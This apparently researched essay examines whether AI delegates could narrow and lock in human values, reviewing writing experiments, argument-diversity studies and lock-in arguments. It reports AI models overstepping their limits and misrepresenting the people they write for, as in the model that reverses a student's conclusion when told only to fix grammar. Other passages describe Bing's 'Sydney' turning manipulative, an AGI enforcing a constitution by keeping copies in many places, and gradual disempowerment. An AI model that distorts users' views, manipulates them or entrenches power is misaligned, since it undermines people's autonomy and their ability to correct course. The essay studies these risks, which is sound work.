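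Writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and 63% of the time they preferred the result to their own. More than half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. Readers, who didn't know that an AI was involved, found the writers more confident and more extreme when they had used AI. Readers' ratings also varied less across the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of 29 qualities. For example, the standard deviation of the writers' apparent confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 on a 100-point scale, a 28% fall in variance. The AI had the most effect on people who had seemed unsure of themselves, making them sound more certain.

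Warning people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more or to choose their own paragraph more often. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help either. Exaggeration fell by about 55% with a method that generated several versions and picked the one predicted to distort the writer's position least, but the method made writers less likely to prefer the AI's paragraph. A company that wants people to use its product would therefore have little reason to adopt it.

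These results concern how readers perceive a text. The experiment did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed, although writers who accept an exaggerated version of their views may later come to hold it. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with an assistant deliberately biased toward one position afterward reported attitudes closer to that position. In a separate test, Röttger and colleagues measured the opinions of 7,996 people immediately after they read a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers about 1.4 points further toward the paragraph's position, on a 100-point scale, than human-written ones did. Since some paragraphs argued for a proposal and others against it, this effect could make readers more divided as easily as more alike.

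AI can also make an essay more neutral. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied on it heavily than among people without it. The heavy users' essays also clustered tightly, while the essays of people who used it only for information or advice were as varied as those written without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as other participants were with theirs.

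The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it. People with weak opinions about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and might have written neutral essays without it. Like Röttger and colleagues, the researchers measured the text from a single session, not whether the writers' beliefs had changed.

Abdulhai and colleagues addressed part of this problem with 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, whereas the models made large changes in a common direction. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did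 not outweigh their drawbacks. A model told to correct only the grammar reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

They also compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detection tool classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were one point higher on average, and those reviews focused less on clarity and significance. The detector can make mistakes, and the reviewers who used AI may have differed from those who didn't. But the evidence comes from work with real consequences, and it covers what people treat as important as well as how they phrase it. If many reviewers submit such judgments, authors will have a reason to change what they write, even if no reviewer's private standards have changed.

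AI made political opinions look more extreme in one writing experiment and left essays more neutral in the other, perhaps because the model was given different information. Röttger and colleagues always gave it the writer's position, which it then stated more forcefully. Heavy users in the essay experiment could give it just the question, leaving it no position to strengthen. A delegate might do both, exaggerating Ruth's recorded views about her work and supplying bland default views about strangers.

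### A narrower stock of arguments

The arguments a delegate brings to guided reflection could matter more than its prose. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions by models from five companies. Within a debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

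In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced the argument that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Other writers discussed how standards of cleanliness vary between cultures, or what purification rituals mean in religion. When models and people had the same main argument, the models' supporting reasons were less varied and more general than the people's.

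Asking the models for diverse essays helped, but a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. All five models together covered 73.9%, including nearly every argument that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. Someone who consults several delegates would therefore hear more arguments than someone with one, but would still miss some, mostly unusual ones.

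This comparison probably overstates the difference from ordinary life. Editors invited the human writers and presumably chose people who would disagree in interesting ways. Ruth's friends might offer her a much narrower range of arguments than nine contributors to a newspaper debate. The study also relied on an AI model to extract and compare the arguments, though human checks mostly agreed with it. It measured only the text that models produced, not whether that text changed anyone's opinions. It shows that many delegates could draw on the same small stock of arguments, which is one condition for the convergence that people who hold the second view expect.

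The rest of the evidence has similar gaps. Simulated voters can become more alike without any real person changing. The ChatGPT logs cover about a year but record topics, not opinions. Only Rahman and colleagues measured both the average and the spread of people's general values, but they did so within one session and had too few participants to detect modest convergence.

### A trial that would settle the matter

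A decisive trial would need to last at least a year, since delegates are supposed to influence people through many small steps. Researchers would recruit adults who don't yet have a delegate, measure their values, and randomly assign each of them to one of four groups:

- a delegate that guides reflection and runs on one company's model
- a similar delegate that runs on another company's model, with clearly different defaults
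- a delegate that carries out instructions but never guides reflection
- no delegate

Comparing the guided groups with the third group would separate the effect of guidance from the effect of having a useful assistant. If money allowed, a fifth group could talk regularly with a trained person about their values, to test whether any shift comes from AI or from the conversations themselves.

Participants would answer the same values questionnaire before the trial, after six months and after twelve. They should answer without their delegate's help and at least several days after last discussing a major decision with it. Otherwise, a temporary shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found could look like a lasting change. The researchers could survey a small random sample immediately after a conversation to measure the temporary shift. They should also ask participants to judge dilemmas they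 have never discussed with the delegate, since people can remember an argument about a familiar case.

The survey has to include everyone in each group, even people who have stopped using their delegate. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 55 people with access to a model declined to have it write any of their essay. If researchers surveyed only the people still using their delegates, they could mistake people leaving for values converging, the same problem as with Krueger and colleagues' simulated news audience.

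Researchers would have to calculate the variance within each company's group and across the combined groups. Suppose two groups of equal size start with the same average and a variance of 1. Over the year, the variance within each group falls to 0.9, while one group's average rises by 0.3 and the other's falls by 0.3. The combined variance is then 0.9 + 0.3² = 0.99. Each company's users have become more alike, but the combined population is almost as varied as before because the two groups have moved apart. A trial with only one company's delegate would have detected the convergence within that group but not the divergence between the groups.

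The trial would also have to be very large. The earlier estimate of 12,000 people per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in variance, assumed a single survey with no measurement error. The thirds of the questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues used had an average reliability of 0.76, meaning that about 76% of the variance in scores reflected real differences between people. At that reliability, a 5% fall in the real variance would appear as a 3.8% fall in the variance of scores, and detecting it would take about 21,000 people per group. With the full questionnaire, which has a reliability of about 0.9, the trial would need roughly 15,000 per group.

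Measuring people before the trial further reduces the number needed, because researchers can adjust for chance differences in the groups' initial spread. If scores a year apart have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is 0.8⁴, or 41%, which leaves about 9,000 people per group, or about 36,000 for four groups. That is a lot for a university to recruit, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could do it easily. Independent researchers should then hold the data and publish the results, since the company would have an interest in finding no effect.

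After twelve months, the researchers would take the delegates away from a random half of each group that had them, then survey everyone again six months later. If the values of people who lost their delegates moved back toward those of the group that never had them, the shift would have depended on continued use. If their values didn't move back, the shift would have lasted at least six months without the delegates.

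The survey should also record what people did during the year. If Ruth moved to the new city, she would have new colleagues, a higher salary and less contact with her parents, and any of these could keep her values from changing back after she lost her delegate. By influencing that one decision, the delegate could affect her values for much longer than it would by influencing her opinions directly.

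## Would a shift in values become permanent?

Suppose Ruth stops using her delegate after it has moved the weight she gives to family ties from 6 to 5. If she is back at 6 within a month, the shift depended on her using the delegate. If she is still at 5 two years later, the shift has lasted without it, though a long visit home might still change her mind. Writers on lock-in fear a worse case, in which nobody is left with both the wish and the power to bring the old values back. Taking delegates away from half the people in a trial would distinguish the first two cases. No trial could detect the third, because it depends on what a whole society can still do decades later.

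"Hard to leave" is also imprecise because, as Will MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), people in power might be able to change their society but never do it. He prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) By that definition, a feature of society locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterward. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

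By this definition, a population could become much more alike without lock-in, as long as its leaders might still change course. Lock-in could also occur in a population that stayed as varied as ever, if a few rulers fixed its future. Qiu and colleagues apply "lock-in" to a population's false beliefs, so evidence for their hypothesis would not by itself show that powerful actors had no alternatives left.

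### Five links from drift to lock-in

Delegates could lead to lock-in if five things happened. People would have to rely on them widely and for a long time, and the delegates would have to filter much of what people learn. Companies would have to train new models on what those people write and choose. Institutions would have to follow the resulting consensus, and someone would need the technology to preserve it indefinitely. As an illustration, if each condition had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Nobody has good estimates of the individual probabilities, so a confident figure for the combined probability would mean very little.

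The first link, lasting reliance on AI, has some support. Chat assistants already have a vast number of users, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to expect reliance to deepen. AI can offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others. As more of social life passes through AI, staying out also becomes a greater disadvantage, and some parts of culture might become as hard to enter without an AI as a court is without a lawyer. But agents that run someone's affairs have been on sale for only a few months, too short a time to show lasting reliance.

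On the second link, Kulveit and colleagues expect people to experience culture increasingly through AI systems that select, interpret and personalize it. Human writers might start to cater to those systems, as video makers already cater to recommendation algorithms. Kim and colleagues' comparison of essays suggests that such a filter would pass on fewer distinct arguments than people produce. We still lack a measurement of how much of a person's information arrives this way, and some of it still comes from other people, as when Ruth hears about her parents from her sister.

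The third link has at least one precedent. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes presented itself as "Sydney", a volatile character that could turn manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney entered the text that companies used to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. A pattern can therefore pass from one company's model to another's through public writing. But Sydney was a personality odd enough for people to notice, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it. A slight preference for careers over parents would attract much less attention. The other main evidence for this link comes from the ChatGPT logs that Qiu and colleagues studied, which they say support it only partially.

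### Institutions that no longer need people

In the double stagnation that Tomašev and colleagues describe, institutions could follow a population's values and then hold them in place. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more radical possibility. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well mainly because they needed people to run them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, work and soldiers has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, while one that lives on oil revenue has less reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, paid most of the tax and staffed the police, every government might likewise have less reason to listen to its citizens.

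They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to repeat them, so a doctrine that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. This didn't stop every harmful idea, but it limited how harmful a lasting one could be. Once AI systems can write, spread and select ideas themselves, an idea could flourish because they can easily process and transmit it, even if it does people no good.

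People could lose influence in this way without changing their values, so a survey of values would not detect the loss. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more means of expression than ever but little power over the states around them. The researchers also expect AI to speed up cultural change, with more extreme ideologies and less time for people to learn to resist them, which is nearly the opposite of stagnation. People can no longer correct their values in either case, whether those values change too fast for them to keep up or stop changing.

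Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to repair a failing one often only moves the problem. If citizens ask the state to protect their culture from AI, the state gains power over what they read and hear. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on it for money, but it no longer needs their taxes.

Delegates could also make a model's default view look like public agreement. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Suppose a legislator consults such a system about care for the elderly, then reads a poll and a thousand letters from voters. If the voters' delegates run on the same model, all three sources may agree because of that model's default, and she would reasonably conclude that the public had reached a settled view.

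The claim that governments respond to those they depend on has historical support, but it is an extrapolation to say that they would stop responding once AI replaced people, since no state has ever been able to do without its population. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe.

### How AGI could preserve a set of values

Past regimes fell because their founders died, their successors disagreed and the world changed in ways they had not expected. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes of collapse, and MacAskill recounts their argument in his Forethought essay. Suppose a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI authority over the military and the police, which would consist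 of AIs and robots built to obey the constitution. It then stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it. Whenever a working copy has learned enough that its goals might have shifted, the power reloads the original to check it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two rival countries could likewise bind themselves to a treaty, if each could verify what the other's AIs would do.

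MacAskill adds other ways that values could become permanent. Rulers might live indefinitely, as biological people or as digital copies. Parents and companies might choose the values of the next generation, most of which could be AI. People might also edit their own beliefs, and a zealot could make himself unable to doubt. The forces that used to upset regimes could also weaken. There would be fewer disruptive inventions left to make, AI could predict floods and epidemics, and a single dominant power would have no rivals. If territory became much easier to defend than to attack, borders could last indefinitely even in a world with many powers.

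None of this has to be available at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The argument works only if each term is safer than the last. If every term carried a 10% risk of failure, the government would have a 35% chance of completing ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fail eventually. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each term, the government would have an 81% chance of never failing.

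MacAskill says he isn't confident that such events will happen. He guesses that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as a variance, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power. He doesn't derive this figure in the essay. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's earlier work, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet competing alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. That objection is fair, but most people would still consider a billion years a very long time.

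This fifth link depends entirely on technology that does not exist, and it could hold without the other four. A dictator could lock in values that he formed without using a delegate. Delegates matter here because they could shift a population's values temporarily at the time those values are locked in. Suppose they raise support for a constitutional clause from 45% to 55% in the year a country adopts it, and support falls back to 45% two years later. In the past, voters could have repealed the clause, but if an AGI enforced it, the temporary shift would have a permanent effect.

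A person with a delegate can already do something faintly similar to editing their own beliefs. Ruth, for example, could tell her delegate never to let anyone talk her out of putting family first, and it could keep opposing arguments away from her. She could cancel the instruction at any time, but she would have less and less reason to.

### Fewer people to notice a mistake

Preserving values that seem good can still do harm, because a society can be badly wrong about something without knowing it, and the people who notice first usually hold unusual views. As values become less varied, the number of these people falls much faster than anyone else is affected.

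Suppose people's positions on some moral question follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and only people at least 3 units above the average can see a shared error. In a population of a million, about 1,350 people are that far out. If the variance falls by 5%, the change the proposed trial was meant to detect, about 1,040 remain. If it falls by half, about 11 remain. The average stays the same in both cases, and most people would notice little difference in their neighbors.

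These figures depend on the bell curve, and real populations often have more people at the extremes than it predicts. The same fall would also remove people whose unusual views are cruel. A society that was sure its average view was right might gladly make that trade. But variety is the better choice as long as power stays dispersed and people can argue freely, because a few people who have seen a real error can persuade the rest, and the majority can outvote a small cruel minority.

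MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty about the future. He thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like, so committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could guide itself toward a near-best outcome. Plausibly, this would be a world with little risk of catastrophe, in which many moral views flourish, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions reflectively. His doubts about whether reflection leads people to the same moral view make it more important to preserve many views, because losing dissenters would matter less if everyone could be expected to reach the truth anyway.

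### What could pull values back

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in these accounts slide toward disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked conflict. People organize against new technologies, governments regulate them, and countries adopt them at different speeds. Some people also show reactance, resisting because they feel someone is taking away their freedom. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

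Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, since a company that insists on human oversight will be slower than its competitors. Jedlička is right that this makes opposition seem weaker than it has often been, though he offers his historical cases mainly as illustrations, and his own mechanisms include path dependence and lock-in. His argument is also hard to apply to delegates, because people rebel against changes they dislike, and Ruth may sincerely endorse the change in her values. A movement against AI might form over lost jobs or privacy without ever objecting to the questions her delegate asked.

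New generations are a slower force but perhaps a more dependable one. MacAskill cites Max Planck, who suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and he thinks moral progress may work the same way. Suppose delegates reduce the variance in values among living adults by 1% a year, while one adult in 80 dies each year and is replaced by a young person. If the young arrive with the original spread of values, the variance levels off at about 56% of its starting level instead of falling toward zero. If they grew up with delegates and arrive with only half the original variance, it levels off at 28%. Preserving some variety in childhood is therefore important.

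Rival models could help in the ways already described if their defaults differ, but competition also puts pressure on companies and states to hand more decisions to AI. Shocks can force people to rethink, as a parent's illness might do for Ruth. In Tomašev and colleagues' basic model, a population always adjusts eventually if conditions then stay the same. But a shock can also frighten people into giving more power to whoever promises safety. Forethought's essay warns against relying on past upheavals as a guide, since a period of unpredictable change can still end in a fixed state, as when a roulette ball settles in a slot.

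### Reluctance to hand over personal decisions

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each read nine of 45 short scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, and in almost a third of those cases people wanted the AI to do nothing. Respondents who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it.

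This is good news for anyone who fears that people will give up their most personal decisions, but it applies mostly to handing a task over. Among people open to some AI involvement, 92% of the answers about the emotional distress scenario asked for help, suggestions or company in working through the problem, and one person wanted "a sounding board". That is very close to guided reflection, so someone could refuse to let a delegate decide anything and still let it shape how they think. Only about 9% of all answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did, although Wheeler and colleagues describe many respondents as wanting to keep some control.

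The reluctance may also fade. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, by 0.16 points on the five-point scale after the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors. Using AI may have made them more comfortable with it, or people who were already comfortable may have been more likely to try it, and a single survey isn't enough to determine which. The respondents were also unusually friendly to AI, with 62% reporting a positive attitude, so the wider public is probably more cautious. All of them were judging imagined agents, and people often accept in practice what they rejected in a questionnaire.

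### A technology that erodes its own demand

Reliance on AI could also collapse by itself without reversing the changes it made to people's values. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which this happens.

In the model, people meet in random pairs, and each person either cooperates or defects. In Ao and Wu's illustrative payoffs, each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they want to cooperate with anyone who will do the same. Nobody can see which type the other person is. Without AI, conditional cooperators can sustain cooperation only if they make up at least half of the population. Below that, everyone defects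 and gets 1.

Suppose each person chooses one of two AI agents to act for them. A moral AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. Each side sees which kind the other has chosen, so choosing the moral AI is a believable promise to cooperate. If a third of people are conditional cooperators, 60% of them choose the moral AI at equilibrium. The rest of them choose the unconstrained one but cooperate whenever they meet a moral AI. No selfish person chooses the moral AI, since it would stop them from exploiting anyone.

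On average, conditional cooperators now earn 1.16 and selfish people earn 1.80. Both earn more than before, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time, for example because others imitate it. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, and as it does, the moral AI protects its users less often and exposes them to exploitation more often. When the share reaches one sixth, nobody uses the moral AI. Everyone goes back to defecting and earning 1, and the share of conditional cooperators is half what it was originally.

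The shift outlives its cause, because nothing in the model brings the lost cooperators back after people abandon the technology. The population has also become more alike, with five in six people now selfish instead of two in three, even though no AI persuaded anyone or talked to them about values.

The result depends on the assumptions that people can't choose whom they meet, that the AIs cost nothing, and that material success alone determines which preferences spread. In reality, parents and schools also pass on values, and cooperative people often seek one another out. When Ao and Wu change the model so that people can only sometimes see which AI the other side has chosen, the erosion stops earlier, leaving more cooperators. The erosion goes a little further if the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, because the technology stays attractive for longer.

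The most hopeful variant lets people refuse to deal with someone after seeing their AI. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Everyone earns 3, so neither type gains on the other. But other equilibria still favor selfish people, and conditional cooperators don't earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium. A right to refuse can therefore stop the loss but not reverse it. In practice, Ruth's delegate should be free to refuse to deal with agents that won't commit to fair dealing.

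### Signs that reversal is getting harder

The most direct sign would come from people who stop using delegates. Suppose people who stop after one year reverse half of the shift in their values within three months, while people who stop after three years need a year to reverse as much. That would mean earlier values become harder to restore with longer use, even if the shift had stopped growing. Repeating the random breaks from delegates every year would show whether this happens. If the shift reversed just as quickly after longer use, that would be good evidence against the second kind of persistence, at least for people who had lived without delegates before.

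To learn whether delegates had changed the values of people who grew up with them, researchers would need to compare the spread of values among 18-year-olds in successive years, including some who grew up without delegates. Once all 18-year-olds have grown up with delegates, nobody will be able to say what their values would have been otherwise. Detecting a shift in training data also requires a comparison from before delegates became common. A company that keeps a large collection of text from that time can still train a model on it and compare its defaults with those of the company's current model.

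Another useful measure is how often minority opinions grow. In a society that can still correct itself, a view held by 5% of people should occasionally spread to 20%. A long period in which this never happened would be worrying, even if surveys still found plenty of disagreement. Contentment would be a poor measure of that ability, because people who had stopped hearing objections would probably report more of it.

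For institutions, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much widely consumed culture still comes from people. A government could also count the laws that only an AI interprets and the public services that people can't use without a delegate. These figures measure how much influence people are losing, but a country could score badly on all of them and still be able to change course.

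The clearest warning that a shift in values was becoming permanent would be a rule that an AI enforces and that no vote or court can amend. A rule with a fixed expiry date would be safer, and MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. An expiry date helps only if the people deciding whether to renew the rule have heard a serious case against it. At each renewal decision, it would therefore be sensible to ask how many of them had heard that case from someone other than their own delegate.
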